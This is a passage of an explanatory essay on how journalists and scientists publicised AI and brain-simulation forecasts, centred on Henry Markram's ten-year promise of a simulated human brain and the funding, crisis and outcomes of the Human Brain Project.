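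He gives two examples of prominent doubters. At a panel discussion in 1961, Minsky offered to bet that an IBM 704, the kind of computer that had simulated Rosenblatt's perceptron, could eventually read handwriting faster than a person. John Pierce, the head of research at Bell Labs, replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" Two years later, Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote that the problem of machines growing smarter than people and taking over was "a long way in the future". Neither Pierce nor Shannon named a year. A collection of predicted dates can't include remarks without dates, so it will tend to leave out people who thought the question too uncertain to answer.

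### Whom reporters mention and quote today

Reporters rely heavily on a few researchers. *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?*, a factsheet by J. Scott Brennen and colleagues for the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, counted mentions in major news outlets, up to September 2019, of the 150 most-cited academic AI researchers in Britain and the 150 most-cited in the United States. The ten most-mentioned researchers received 77% of the mentions in Britain and 70% in the United States, while more than half of the researchers in each country had none. The 16% with ties to industry received 65% of all mentions but only 18% of academic citations.

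Academic standing does not explain this pattern, since the researchers found no significant relation between citations and news mentions. One journalist they interviewed said that when reporters, particularly broadcasters, find somebody with "a plausible manner" who speaks well, they stick with that person for perhaps too long. Some of the journalists interviewed also reused quotations from other outlets, so one appearance led to more. Fame may also partly explain the company ties, because technology companies were hiring the best-known academics.

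A source's stake in the technology may matter more than whether the source works for a company. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) analyses 208 articles about AI that the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal published between July 2021 and June 2022. Of these, 155 cited someone from a company, 134 cited an expert from outside a company, and eight cited an activist. The paper also examines whether the people cited had a stake in the AI product under discussion, as a university scientist describing their own system would.

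| People cited in the article | Number of articles | Mainly positive about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Only people with a stake in the product | 52 | 71% |
| People with a stake, and others | 115 | 46% |
| Nobody with a stake | 41 | 12% |

The sources may not have caused all of this difference. An article about a new product will naturally quote its makers, and an article about a scandal may quote only critics. The journalists also did more than repeat what they heard. Of the articles that cited only interested parties, 21% were still mainly negative, usually because the writer added their own criticism.

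In the same study, Vicsek and colleagues found that most articles made no grandiose claims about AI, and that disappointment was a more frequent theme than wild enthusiasm. This is evidence against the common complaint that the press constantly exaggerates AI. Extravagant language was usually confined to a sentence or two connected with someone from industry who was developing the product. However, the articles all predate ChatGPT and come from a year when AI received less coverage than in the years just before and after.

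German newspaper coverage after ChatGPT's release looks more balanced. In *Who dominates the discourse on ChatGPT?*, Lüders, Promies and colleagues examined ten publications from November 2022 to April 2024 and found that scientists and businesspeople appeared about equally often. But people with practical experience developing AI dominated the discussion, and independent assessments of how the technology worked were scarce.

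Three men received almost three-quarters of the coverage of AI leaders in 2025, according to *OpenAI owns the AI conversation* by Carma, a media-monitoring company. Sam Altman of OpenAI received 33%, Elon Musk 27% and Jensen Huang of Nvidia 13%, while Dario Amodei of Anthropic received 4%. Carma examined 12,000 articles from 500 leading outlets in 37 markets. Some of that coverage will have been about lawsuits, share prices or politics, so these figures measure fame better than they measure whose forecasts reach readers. Tech Policy Press' *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* addresses that question more directly, and found a focus on people at commercial technology companies "especially as quoted sources and not just covered subjects".

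All these studies measured who gets attention or how favourable the articles were. A direct test of whether researchers in the news are typical of their field would require asking them and their less famous colleagues to forecast the same thing, which none of these studies did.

### Time's 100 and the American public

*The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) compares famous AI figures with ordinary Americans. It started with Time magazine's 2023 list of the 100 most influential people in AI, which included 43 chief executives, founders and co-founders. Time's editors tried to cover different sectors, roles and regions, so the list is probably more varied than everyday news coverage.

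The researchers extracted hopes and fears from Time's interviews with the 100 people on its list. They then recruited 330 people who matched the US population in age, sex, ethnicity and political leaning, and had them repeatedly choose one item from pairs drawn from 20 of those hopes and 20 of those fears. These choices produced a ranking of what mattered most to the public. The researchers scored each group on Time's list by the average rank of the concerns its members had raised, weighted by how often they raised them. A score of 0 meant full agreement with the public, 0.5 was no better than chance, and 1 meant complete disagreement.

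People under 38 on the list matched the public most closely, followed by academics and people who were not billionaires. Older people matched it least, and billionaires and people working in Silicon Valley also tended to match it poorly. Women and people of colour on the list were not a close match for women and people of colour in the public.

Participants ranked only concerns that the famous people had raised, so a worry that none of the 100 mentioned could not affect the scores. Time had also tailored each interview to the person's achievements, and a founder asked about a product will talk about it. Moreira and colleagues suggest that the influential figures seem to stress regulation to draw attention away from making money, but a list of hopes and fears can't establish a motive. The study also compares these figures with the public, and on values rather than predicted dates. Someone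 on Time's list could share few of the public's priorities and still have views about the speed of AI progress that are ordinary for an AI researcher.

### When an untypical source knows more

An atypical source can still be a good one. Hinton's confidence in neural networks was unusual for decades, so a reporter who interviewed a more typical researcher in those years would have represented the field better but missed the view that turned out to be right.

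Another reason to pay attention to the heads of the strongest laboratories is that they can see test results and plans for new systems before outsiders do. A typical researcher may be judging from published work that is already out of date. If progress is fast, the median view of the field could be too cautious because most researchers have not seen the latest evidence.

This argument is stronger for claims about what systems can do now than for long-range forecasts. Lüders and colleagues distinguish the practical skill of building AI from the theoretical knowledge needed to explain how it works and where its limits are. A person may have only one of these. Running a laboratory prepares someone well to judge what its next model will do, but less obviously to predict when machines will match people at everything or how that would affect employment.

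The writer's reason for choosing a source also matters. If five researchers have the same evidence, their predicted dates differ largely because of temperament and guesswork, and the earliest is more likely than the others to be too early. If one has seen an important result that the others have not, an unusual date from that researcher may be informative. Readers of a profile can seldom tell which is the case, because such results are often confidential and the researcher who knows about them may also be raising money. Researchers with inside knowledge can also disagree, as Hinton and LeCun do about AI's dangers.

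## How did "ten years" become the promise of brain simulation?

Henry Markram had inside knowledge and was also raising money. By 2005 his laboratory at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne (EPFL) had spent ten years recording from thousands of neurons in young rats. That summer he and IBM launched the Blue Brain Project, whose long-term aim was brain simulation, meaning a computer model that reproduces the activity of a brain from its cells and connections. For the next eight years, articles about him kept putting a simulated human brain about ten years away. Markram had supplied that figure, at first with conditions, but the headlines left most of them out.

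### What Blue Brain had built by 2008

Mammals use the neocortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, for perception and complex thought. Some scientists believe that it consists of one basic circuit, the cortical column, repeated many times. Markram's team modelled a single column from the brain of a two-week-old rat. The column was about half a millimetre wide and contained about 10,000 neurons with 30 million connections.

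Markram (2006) described the method in Nature Reviews Neuroscience. The team started from three-dimensional digital drawings of real neurons and made thousands of slightly different copies. They gave each copy a set of ion channels, the proteins that let electric charge in and out of a cell, and adjusted the channels until the copy fired like a real neuron. Software then packed the neurons into a column and found where their branches touched. It turned some of those contacts into working connections, in proportions that matched laboratory statistics. The team did not copy the wiring of any real column, because nobody had mapped one. Finally, they assigned each neuron to its own processor in an IBM supercomputer.

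When the team gave the column a simulated electrical pulse, signals spread between its layers and moved back and forth, as they do in slices of living brain. Markram (2012) stressed in *Scientific American* that nobody had programmed this behaviour. The column was a serious achievement, since the most advanced earlier model had 3,650 neurons, each much less detailed. But it had no body and no connection to the rest of a brain. In *InSilico* (2021), Noah Hutton's documentary about the project, the neuroscientist Sebastian Seung asks how anyone would have known if the activity pattern was wrong. He thought the neurons were realistic but the connections between them were "highly unrealistic".

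### Two different estimates in 2006

The ten-year figure dates from the start of the project. In June 2005 Charles Peck, who led IBM's side, thought it should be feasible to simulate an entire human brain in ten to 15 years. The Economist's *Modelling the brain* (2005) reported that his estimate depended on computing power continuing to grow in line with Moore's law, the industry's long record of doubling it every year or two. The same month Otis Port of BusinessWeek wrote that Markram hoped to build a cellular-level model of the whole brain, which might take a decade.

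Markram made the estimate himself in a February 2006 journal article, writing that a model of the entire brain at the cellular level "will probably take the ...". He did not specify the species, but he expected detailed models of mammalian brains, including the human one, in the near future. He added that even if he was wrong by "a decade or two", this was the blink of an eye in human evolution. Later accounts soon left out this margin of error, which was at least as long as the forecast itself.

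Three months later, in a lecture in Boston, he gave a much longer timeline. According to Boston University's *Mind over matter*, he said that the project was "probably going to outlive all of us" and might not be finished "in our lifetime". He said that neuroscientists needed much more data about the brain, and that the rat column alone would take up to two more years.

The two statements can be reconciled. The project also planned to model the brain's molecules, which would take much longer than modelling its cells, and Markram may have had that larger task in mind in Boston. But the university's report described his eventual goal as a biologically accurate replica of the human brain, so its readers would have taken him to mean that they might never see one. Rosenblatt was more careful with specialists than with the public, but Markram made the bolder of his two statements in a journal for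 neuroscientists.

### Jonah Lehrer's profile in Seed

In March 2008 the science magazine Seed published *Out of the Blue*, a long profile of Markram and his project. Lehrer (2008) reported that the column was finished and working, and that the sceptics, "for the most part, have been proven wrong". Lehrer also reported that the team would model a complete rat brain within two years and put it in a robot rat, and that Markram believed he could model a human brain in ten years or less.

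Lehrer describes Markram as tall and slim, in jeans and tailored shirts, with an aquiline nose and a "lustrous mop of dirty blond hair". He could pass for a European playboy if his eyes weren't bloodshot from lack of sleep. He starts work at nine and usually stays until the campus is deserted. These details make Markram seem both glamorous and devoted, but they have no bearing on whether a brain simulation will work. A reader who can't judge the neuroscience can easily take his devotion as a reason for confidence.

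The boldest forecast in the article comes in the middle of this description. Lehrer says Markram has a talent for "eloquent soundbites" and gives an example in brackets: "In ten years, this computer will be talking to us." Lehrer calls such conjectures grandiose, but he does not examine this one.

The article gives the conditions for the ten-year date much later, and readers who remembered only the sound bite missed them. Markram thought that a human brain would need about 500 petabytes of data, roughly 200 times what Google's servers then held. With 2008 technology, the computer would fill several football fields and use about $3 billion of electricity a year. He expected to succeed in ten years only if computers kept getting faster at the same exponential pace and became more energy-efficient.

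Lehrer's verdict on the sceptics is also weaker than it looks. He names only one, Terry Sejnowski of the Salk Institute, who had said Blue Brain was "bound to fail" because the mind was too mysterious to model. A working simulation of a piece of rat cortex does not answer that objection. Lehrer quotes no outside scientist on the finished column. Only Markram and his project manager, Felix Schürmann, assess it, and Schürmann says the simulation is reaching the point where it gives better results than an experiment.

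Lehrer goes further than either of them and calls the virtual neurons "more real than reality". When Schürmann shows him a 3-D film of the column, set to "The Blue Danube", Lehrer writes, "I'm watching the supercomputer think." Hutton saw a similar film, set to the same waltz, on his first tour of the project.

The forecast of a complete rat brain in two years deserved more scrutiny than it got. Lehrer offers it as proof that Markram's ambitions are "grounded in concrete steps". A rat's brain has about 200 million neurons, 20,000 times as many as the column. If computing power doubled every 18 months, a 20,000-fold increase would take about 21 years. The forecast is also hard to reconcile with what Lehrer had just written, that even an invertebrate's nervous system was too much for the world's fastest supercomputer.

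Like Darrach's article on Shakey, the profile contains cautious passages. Lehrer notes that the simulation is still only one circuit and that Markram has no idea what will happen when he scales it up. Markram says that failure might be more interesting than success, because scientists would have to ask what was missing.

### From the TED stage to the headlines

Markram spoke in July 2009 at TEDGlobal, a conference in Oxford whose talks reach a large audience online. The organizers' biography of him quotes the Seed profile, including his claim that a simulated brain would do "everything". They also wrote, without conditions, that he would "soon" simulate a whole rat brain in real time.

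Markram (2009) began his talk *A brain in a supercomputer* by saying that his mission was to build a detailed, realistic computer model of the human brain. He ended by saying he hoped the audience was at least partly convinced that building a brain was not impossible. "We can do it within 10 years," he said, and "if we do succeed", the project would send a hologram to talk to them. Success was the only condition left. He mentioned that the work needed a very big computer, but not that computers would have to become vastly more powerful.

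The BBC's report appeared while the conference was still going on. In *Artificial brain '10 years away'*, Fildes (2009) ran two sentences of Markram's closing words together and added "human" before "brain". The addition was fair enough, since Markram had named the human brain at the start. The headline left out the "if", and the report's opening line went further, promising a "detailed, functional" artificial brain. Markram had not used the word "functional", though a hologram that can talk to an audience does suggest it.

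BBC News revised the story several times. In one version, the editors changed a statement that Markram had "built" elements of a rat brain to say that he had "simulated" them, which described his existing work more accurately but left the ten-year prediction unchanged. Other outlets also reported the prediction directly. The New Atlas headline was *Scientist predicts functional artificial brain in 10 years*, and New Electronics' *Thinking outside the box* opened by saying that a "fully functioning" simulated brain could be a reality within that time.

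Soon afterwards, Markram added a different condition in an interview with Discover, *The Man Who Builds Brains*. He said that computers and methods of gathering data would make a human brain model possible within ten years, and that in practice "the only limitation is funding". He thought the computers alone might cost a billion dollars. He also now expected a model of the whole rat brain in three years. In its introduction, the magazine wrote that he "insists" a fully functioning model can be built within a decade, but did not mention the funding condition.

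In June 2012, Markram was leading a bid for a European grant of up to €1 billion. He wrote in Scientific American that month that scientists could be running the first simulations of the human brain by the end of the decade, when supercomputers would be powerful enough. A chart with the article put a complete simulation of the rodent brain in 2014 and of the human brain in 2023. After Markram won the grant, Jonathon Keats opened his 2013 profile for Wired with the Oxford talk. Keats told readers that the plan, if it worked, would deliver a fully sentient hologram within a decade, although Markram had said only that the hologram would talk.

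| Date | Source | Whole rodent brain | Human brain | Condition or caution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2005 | The Economist, citing IBM's Peck | None given | 10 to 15 years | Moore's law continues |
| February 2006 | Markram, journal article | None given | "Probably" a decade for an entire brain, species not named | Could be out by a decade or two |
| May 2006 | Boston University | None given | Perhaps not in our lifetime | Much more data needed |
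| March 2008 | Lehrer | 2 years | 10 years or less | Faster and more efficient computers |
| July 2009 | Markram, TED talk | None given | Within 10 years | "If we do succeed" |
| About 2009–10 | Discover | 3 years | Within 10 years | Funding |
| June 2012 | Markram, magazine article | 2014 | First simulations by 2020, complete in 2023 | Powerful enough computers |

As the years passed, the predicted simulation of a human brain stayed about ten years away. The rodent brain was the better test of the timetable because its predicted date came first. That date slipped from 2010 to about 2013 and then to 2014, but the headlines were about the human brain.

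### Did the media turn a vision into a goal?

At least one listener took Markram's ten years literally. Hutton had studied neuroscience at college and wanted to make a film about it, but the scientists he approached told him the deepest answers might be centuries away. Then he saw the TED talk and decided to film Markram for ten years. He says in the film that he began it because a scientist had "attached his bold idea to a timeline". This is unusually good evidence that a public promise changed what someone did, because Hutton is explaining his own decision. By the end, he thought it had been arbitrary to take the timeline at face value, as he had at 22, when he believed "the powerful words of heroes".

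When the ten years were up in 2019, Ruairi Mackenzie of the website Technology Networks asked Markram whether he had failed. In *The Markram Interviews Part Three*, Markram replied that he had meant his statements as "vision statements of what we would like to do". He said the media's version of the goal was quite different from the scientific goals in his grants, which set out milestones for independent experts to review. He also said that if he could start again, he would do more to counter "the media hype". At the time, his team expected a first draft of a whole mouse brain between 2024 and 2028, and the human brain was not yet on Blue Brain's schedule.

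Some of this defence is sound. Reporters did drop his conditions and add words such as "functional", and he had told his Boston audience that they might not live to see the work completed. *The Blue Brain Project* (2007), a conference abstract about the column, describes it as a tool for researchers and a way to explore how the circuit functions, which is a much more modest aim than a talking hologram.

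But the ten-year estimate came from Markram, not from journalists, and he was the one who made it a goal. He had published the estimate in a scientific journal and repeated it on stage in front of cameras. In Scientific American he wrote that a complete simulation of the human brain "is the goal" of the project. In Hutton's film he says, "Our goal is to have a human brain simulation within these 10 years." When Hutton asked on an early visit what kept him going, Markram answered that he wanted to see the brain built in ten years, "as I said", and that it was going to be built. Some years later, after hundreds of neuroscientists had signed a letter criticizing his European project, he told Hutton that he had to tone down the message, but he still seemed to expect success, adding that "this is going to happen".

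His colleagues also remembered conditions that he had not always stated. Eilif Muller, a senior scientist on the project, told Hutton that Markram had promised a brain in ten years if he got enough money. Hutton could not remember any mention of money in the Oxford TED talk. Both were right, because Markram stated that condition to Discover but not in the talk.

Christof Koch, a neuroscientist who had worked with Markram and got on well with him, offered Hutton another explanation. He thought Markram had two personalities, a very sober "fantastic scientist" and a "PR minded messiah" who made ridiculous statements. This is a colleague's impression, but it would explain the difference between the lecture in Boston and the talk in Oxford. A conversation near the end of the film also gives the vision defence some support. When Markram and his colleagues discuss whether to talk about 2030, 2040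 or 2050, he says that 2050 "just makes people think beyond the boundaries". He was judging the date by its effect on an audience, and the people who heard his earlier dates could not have known whether he had chosen them the same way.

### How long would the computers have taken?

The neurologist Steven Novella checked the promise with simple arithmetic while the conference was still on. His blog post *Artificial Brain in 10 Years?* (2009) quotes Markram in the BBC's wording. Assuming a brain of 100 billion neurons, Novella estimated that computers would take 36 years to get from one column to a whole brain.

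The usual estimate is now 86 billion neurons, which changes the answer only slightly:

86,000,000,000 ÷ 10,000 = 8,600,000

The project needed computing power to double roughly 23 times, which multiplies it by about 8.4 million. At one doubling every 18 months, that takes about 35 years. Counting from 2008, a computer able to simulate a human brain at the same level of detail would arrive in about 2043. Keeping the promise made in Oxford would have required computing power to double about every five months.

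Counting connections instead of neurons gives a similar result. The human brain has about 100 trillion connections, 3.3 million times as many as the column, which works out to about 33 years.

This calculation leaves out several ways to go faster. Markram wrote in 2006 that his computer could handle up to 100,000 detailed neurons if each processor simulated ten. Starting from 100,000 saves about five years. A bigger machine would have saved another six, since his had four racks of processors and IBM's design allowed 64. He thought that more efficient software could cut the computing required by a factor of between 100 and 1,000, and that specially designed chips could cut it much further. At the top of his ranges, these savings multiply to a factor of ten million. He concluded that a human brain simulation might be possible "in principle" even with existing technology.

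This argument explains how an informed person could have believed the ten-year promise. But it depended on every saving being close to its maximum, and on chips that nobody had yet designed for the purpose. If the software had become 1,000 times more efficient and nothing else had changed, the wait would still have been about 20 years.

Other omissions make the estimate too short. Muller told Hutton that the project's first really large simulation needed eight hours to reproduce four seconds of activity, which made it 7,200 times slower than a living brain. A hologram that could hold a conversation would have to run at normal speed, and closing that gap would take another 13 doublings, or about 19 years.

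The most important omission is knowledge of how the brain is wired, which a faster computer does not provide. Jeff Lichtman, another neuroscientist in the film, says that nobody knew the complete wiring of even one cortical neuron. Markram's answer was that he did not need to measure everything. He told Discover that once 5% or 10% of the data was in the model, it constrained almost everything else, so the team could work out the rest. He tried to do this with his method for placing connections, but Seung and Lichtman doubted that it could replace measurement.

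By the time he spoke to Mackenzie, Markram gave missing data as the first reason for the delay. He had expected neuroscientists everywhere to share their results in common databases, but progress had been slower than he hoped. Simulating a human brain would need a computer 1,000 times more powerful than the one his project was using, a far smaller gap than in 2006. Koch had pointed to the same difficulty with a much simpler animal, the roundworm C. elegans. Scientists still did not understand its brain, although it has only 302 neurons, far fewer than Blue Brain's column.

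## Did publicity win the Human Brain Project its money, and what did the money produce?

In January 2013 the European Commission chose Markram's Human Brain Project as one of two research "flagships", each with a planned budget of €1 billion over ten years. The project received about €600 million and closed in 2023 without having simulated a human brain. Bold promises probably helped Markram win the competition, but it is much less clear that articles about him did, because the Commission kept its jurors' names secret and none of them has explained the choice.

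### How the Commission chose

The European Commission first called for such projects in April 2009, according to *FET Flagships* (2014), its staff paper on the programme. It wanted research that would spend about ten years on a grand scientific challenge and give European industry an advantage. It invited proposals in 2010, received 21 eligible ones and picked six finalists. It offered each finalist about €1.5 million to refine its plan for a year, according to its memo *Digital Agenda* (2011). Besides Markram's simulation, the finalists proposed work on graphene (a form of carbon one atom thick), robot companions, sensors that need no power supply, individualized medicine, and the management of complex social systems.

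In *Why the Human Brain Project Went Wrong*, published in Scientific American in 2015, the journalist Stefan Theil reported that a jury of 25 experts made the final choice. At least one was a neuroscientist, and the rest came from other fields. The Commission told the magazine that it withheld their names to protect them from personal and professional repercussions. Officially, the jurors considered scientific excellence, the soundness of each plan and its likely value to Europe.

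Most of them therefore had to judge a plan to simulate the brain without being brain scientists. According to MacKenzie's idea of the certainty trough, people in this position tend to feel surest about a technology. But unlike magazine readers, they had detailed blueprints to read.

### Did promises win the money?

Christoph Ebell, the project's new executive director when Theil interviewed him, thought the competition rewarded exaggeration. He described meetings in which someone tells the scientists to write up their plans "in a more exciting way". The scientists promise more, and then everyone, including them, repeats the bigger promise. Ebell said that "with so much money at stake, the feedback loop is very effective". He named no particular meeting, and as the new head of a project in trouble he had a reason to blame the system that had created it. But his account is specific about how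 the exaggeration grew and puts some of the blame on scientists.

Timothy O'Leary, a Cambridge neuroscientist outside the project, has a similar view. He doubts that it would have won funding without "some kind of ridiculously ambitious goal", according to *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*, a 2023 article by Miryam Naddaf that Scientific American republished from Nature.

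Markram's ten-year promise reached the Commission, whose 2014 staff paper gives the project's aim as "building a realistic computer model of the brain by 2023". This is the promise from the TED talk with a later starting date. The proposal itself was more careful. In *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment*, an evaluation for the Commission, Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues (2024) quote the proposal's aim as building a computing infrastructure for a worldwide effort and "ultimately to emulate the computational capabilities of the brain". That sentence sets no deadline, which gives some support to Markram's later claim that his grants had more modest goals than the ones in the media.

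The rival explanation is that the Commission wanted an industrial showcase and would have funded some grand project anyway. Ebell gave evidence for this too, saying that the idea began with politicians who wanted to help European industry catch up, and that Markram "told them exactly what they wanted to hear". The Commission proposed the flagships three months before Markram spoke in Oxford, so his talk cannot have inspired them. Yves Frégnac, a French neuroscientist who belonged to the project, recalled that Markram and a physicist colleague strengthened its computing side in the last stage of the competition because the competition was about information technology. In that case, the available funding influenced what the project promised at least as much as those promises helped to win it.

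The European Commission also used publicity for its own purposes. It announced the winners in a press release, *Graphene and Human Brain Project win largest research excellence award in history* (2013), while governments were still negotiating the EU's next research budget. In it, Commission Vice President Neelie Kroes praised Europe as a "knowledge superpower" and urged those governments to agree on an ambitious budget within weeks. The US Navy had publicized the perceptron for much the same reason.

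The industrial motive explains why there was money to win, but not why a brain simulation beat robot companions or individualized medicine. All six finalists had been through a contest that rewarded ambition, and if the winners had been drawn by lot, each would have had a one-in-three chance. Ebell argued that the project won because any politician would love to announce that Europeans were building a brain. That appeal probably helped, and Markram was unusually good at conveying it. But no known testimony or minutes show that press coverage improved the project's chances.

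### Two projects without a star

The Graphene Flagship won the same prize on the same day without a famous visionary. Its leaders at Chalmers University in Sweden only loosely coordinated a large network of universities and companies. It had a different kind of prestige, since the Commission's press release mentioned its four Nobel laureates. Its success shows that a finalist could win without one person's vision, but Markram's vision may still have helped him.

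Theil reported that the graphene project had avoided controversy and that companies were joining it quickly. He credited its open structure, but also its easier task of finding commercial uses for a known material. Markram's team had to fill large gaps in basic knowledge, and a less dominant leader would have faced the same gaps.

The United States announced its own brain programme, the BRAIN Initiative, in April 2013. President Obama called it "the next great American project", but many neuroscientists objected that its goals were vague and that it would take money from other research. In response, the National Institute of Mental Health put the programme on hold and appointed 15 leading brain scientists, who held public workshops and spent a year working out a plan. Under the resulting programme, many teams competed for grants to develop tools for measuring and stimulating the brain.

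Grand language also helped to sell this project. Thomas Insel, the institute's director, told Theil that members of Congress always asked him for the new idea and did not want to pay for "more of the same". But the American scientists got to change the plan near the start, while critics in Europe had to organize a revolt after the project there had begun.

### The open letter of 2014

In 2014 Markram and the other two members of the project's executive committee cut most of its cognitive neuroscience, the study of how the brain produces abilities such as memory and perception, and eighteen laboratories lost their place. On 7 July, more than 150 neuroscientists published their *Open message to the European Commission concerning the Human Brain Project* (2014). They wrote that the project was "not on course", too narrow in its approach and badly governed, and they asked for a transparent review.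 If the Commission refused, they wanted it to move the money to broader neuroscience, preferably as grants to individual researchers, and they pledged not to apply for the projects meant to support the flagship. More than 800 people eventually signed.

The signatories had an interest in the outcome, since laboratories like theirs would compete for those grants. They also knew far more about the brain than most of the jury did. In their letter, they objected to what the project was studying and who controlled it, and did not mention Markram's ten-year promise. The usual account, which blames the crisis on overpromising alone, is therefore too simple.

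The project's members replied that they were "saddened" by a letter that divided the field and invited the critics to talk, according to New Electronics' *Human Brain Project responds to open letter*. Science|Business' *Human Brain project retains the confidence of the EU* (2014) reported that the Commission was confident its existing evaluation would deal with the complaints, but agreed to examine the project's management.

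That September the project's board began a mediation. A committee of 27 scientists from inside and outside the project heard both sides and, with two dissenters, agreed with the critics on almost every point. The committee was not wholly neutral. Peter Dayan of University College London, for example, had signed the open letter. But the conflicts of interest the committee described in March 2015 were matters of fact. Markram and two colleagues controlled the board that distributed the money, and he and several other board members received funds for their own projects. He also belonged to every board that was meant to advise him.

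The committee criticized the project for raising "unrealistic expectations" and told it to set a few concrete goals it could achieve in time, bring back cognitive neuroscience, and explain its aims honestly. That month, the Commission's own reviewers also told the project "to avoid at all costs creating unrealistic expectations", as quoted in The Scientist's *Human Brain Project Reviewed*. Six months earlier, the Commission's staff were still describing a realistic model of the brain by 2023.

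By then Markram had lost control. Physics Today's *Changes on the horizon for Europe’s Human Brain Project* (2015) reports that the board voted on 26 February to disband the three-person executive committee. A larger board replaced the committee. The project restored cognitive neuroscience and made its research groups reapply for money every two years.

### How reporters and a film-maker revised the story

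Three years after printing Markram's own article, Scientific American published Theil's investigation, which described the project as in disarray. Theil disclosed that the magazine had run the earlier article and that it shared a part-owner with Frontiers, a scientific publisher Markram had co-founded. He reported on Markram's failings as a manager but put most of the blame on the Commission, whose role few earlier stories had examined. One weakness of the article is that Markram could not respond, because his managers had forbidden him to speak to the press.

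Other journalists returned to Markram's deadline, which had made his prediction easy to repeat and also made it easy to check. In July 2019, exactly ten years after the TED talk, Orbiter's *Unfulfilled Promises* (2019) quoted the prediction and added, "He did not succeed."

In his documentary, Hutton reached a wider verdict by showing how his own belief faded. Destexhe (2021), a neuroscientist at the French research agency CNRS, judged the film's timeline quite accurate for Blue Brain but stressed that the Human Brain Project was very different. Frégnac thought the film was one-sided because it focused on Markram and Hutton and covered little of the science. Both objections are fair. The film corrected the admiring profiles but shared their form, so a viewer could easily conclude that the fate of a project with hundreds of scientists depended on one man.

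### An economy of promises

Scholars had begun to study Markram's promises while the project was still young. In *Narrators of Neuromyth* (2014), Jan-Jurjen Koksma, who had trained as a neuroscientist, examined five of Markram's papers and the early episodes of Hutton's film, which first appeared online in yearly instalments. He uses "neuromyth" for a story that claims to reveal some ultimate truth about human nature, and argues that scientists and the public tell such stories together.

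Koksma thought ten years was an effective period to promise because it is long enough that almost anything might happen, but short enough to feel urgent. He also noticed that the project's own ten years ran from 2013, which perhaps gave Markram another four years. But his main complaint was that Markram promised to "understand" and "build" the brain without defining either word. The prediction therefore had a date but no resolution criterion, so nobody could say what would count as success.

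Even when Markram played down the project, he could end up making promises. He told Science in 2011 that the result would be "far more boring" than the public hoped, something like a large telescope or a hospital scanner. He then described how doctors would use it to simulate a patient's response to a drug before prescribing it. Koksma did not think Markram was unusual in making such promises. Neuroscientists routinely open papers on basic research with statistics about disease, because journals and funders expect it.

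He also compared citations as a rough sign of what colleagues valued. By April 2014, a 1997 paper with Markram as lead author, on how connections between neurons change, had 2,311 citations, against 669 for his 2006 article on Blue Brain. The older paper had been in print about twice as long, so the gap is much smaller per year, at roughly 136 citations against 84.

In 2021 Frégnac used Koksma's study in a broader argument about funding. In an "economy of promises", he argued, people justify a project partly by the results they promise, as if those results were certain. A ten-year deadline suits funders, who can expect to see the outcome in their lifetimes, and scientists, who can hope that technology will improve in the meantime or blame a lack of money if it doesn't. Once the funders have spent enough, they cannot easily withdraw, so they have to find some sense in which the project succeeded.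 Frégnac reported that some Commission officials who oversaw the Human Brain Project shared this view.

This is a sharper version of what Brown and Michael found in xenotransplantation, and it has the same weakness. Koksma and Frégnac describe the promises well, but neither had evidence from the jury's deliberations. Frégnac's argument implies that the funder will say little about the original promise in its final verdict, and outsiders can check that. The evaluation by Pipa and colleagues partly supports him. They describe the project's specific objective as a computing infrastructure for neuroscience and judge it a success. The original proposal did include that infrastructure, but the Commission had told the public to expect a model of the brain.

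### Why €1 billion became €607 million

The €1 billion was a target, and most of it had not been secured when the Commission announced it. The Commission promised "one billion euros each" in the opening lines of its press release, but said further down that the winners would receive up to €54 million from the current programme, about 5% of the headline figure. The rest depended on future EU budgets, national governments, universities and industry. Five days earlier, Abbott (2013) had explained in *Billion-euro brain simulation and graphene projects win European funds* that the Commission would pay only half.

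Naddaf reported that the project received €607 million in the end, including €406 million from the EU. The remaining €201 million must have come from partners.

| Source of money | Planned | Received |
|---|---|---|
| EU | €500 million | €406 million |
| National governments and other partners | €500 million | €201 million |
| Total | €1,000 million | €607 million |

Partners accounted for about three-quarters of the shortfall, assuming the plan and the final total count the same kinds of contribution. Pipa and colleagues describe the whole €607 million as EU funding, but EBRAINS, the project's successor organization, states in *Human Brain Project* that the figure includes partners' money, which is consistent with Naddaf's account.

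National agencies were reluctant to join, as Research Professional News reported from the mediation in 2015. The open letter may have made this worse, because its signatories had promised to boycott the projects that partners were supposed to fund, but it was not the only cause. *FET Flagships Interim Evaluation* (Carrozza, Brogren and colleagues, 2017) found that attracting national and private money had been harder than expected for the graphene flagship as well. Even so, journalists kept reporting the target as if the project had received it. As late as 2023, Upworthy Science's *How the Human Brain Project Built a Mind of its Own* put the funding at about a billion euros.

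### What the project delivered

The project never simulated a whole human brain. More than 500 scientists took part, and they published over 3,000 papers. Their most widely useful product is probably a three-dimensional atlas that maps more than 200 brain areas. It is based on thin slices of brains from several people, so it shows how much individuals differ. Researchers can use it through EBRAINS, an online platform with data, software and access to supercomputers. By September 2023 the platform had 8,475 users from about 1,500 institutions.

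The project also paid for software that let outside researchers use two brain-inspired computers, SpiNNaker and BrainScaleS, which had begun in earlier projects. One team also mapped a part of the hippocampus, a region important for memory, with about 5 million neurons and 40 billion connections. A human brain has about 17,000 times as many neurons.

The most promising medical result came from a method much less detailed than Markram's. Viktor Jirsa of Aix-Marseille University and his colleagues build a model of an epilepsy patient's brain from scans and other measurements. The model represents the average activity of large populations of neurons, so it needs far less computing power than one that simulates each cell. The team uses it to estimate where seizures begin, and surgeons can use that estimate when deciding what to remove. A French trial of 356 patients is testing whether this makes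 surgery more successful. The results were pending when Pipa and colleagues finished their evaluation in July 2024.

Jirsa told Upworthy Science that the method would not have reached a trial without the Human Brain Project. Lucy Xiaolu Wang, an economist who studies the project, thought it was too early to draw a clear link between its work and better patient care. The two views are compatible, since reaching a trial is an achievement even before anyone knows the result.

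Pipa and colleagues are enthusiastic about most of this, and the Commission official whose department funded the project wrote the foreword to their evaluation, so their criticisms carry extra weight. They found that some good studies had no clear connection to the rest of the project, that work on brain-inspired AI was fragmented, and that few doctors had taken up its first platform for sharing medical data. Frégnac was blunter about the fragmentation, telling Naddaf, "I don't see the brain; I see bits of the brain." The evaluation also gives inconsistent patent counts, with 92 filings in one place and 47 granted or pending in another.

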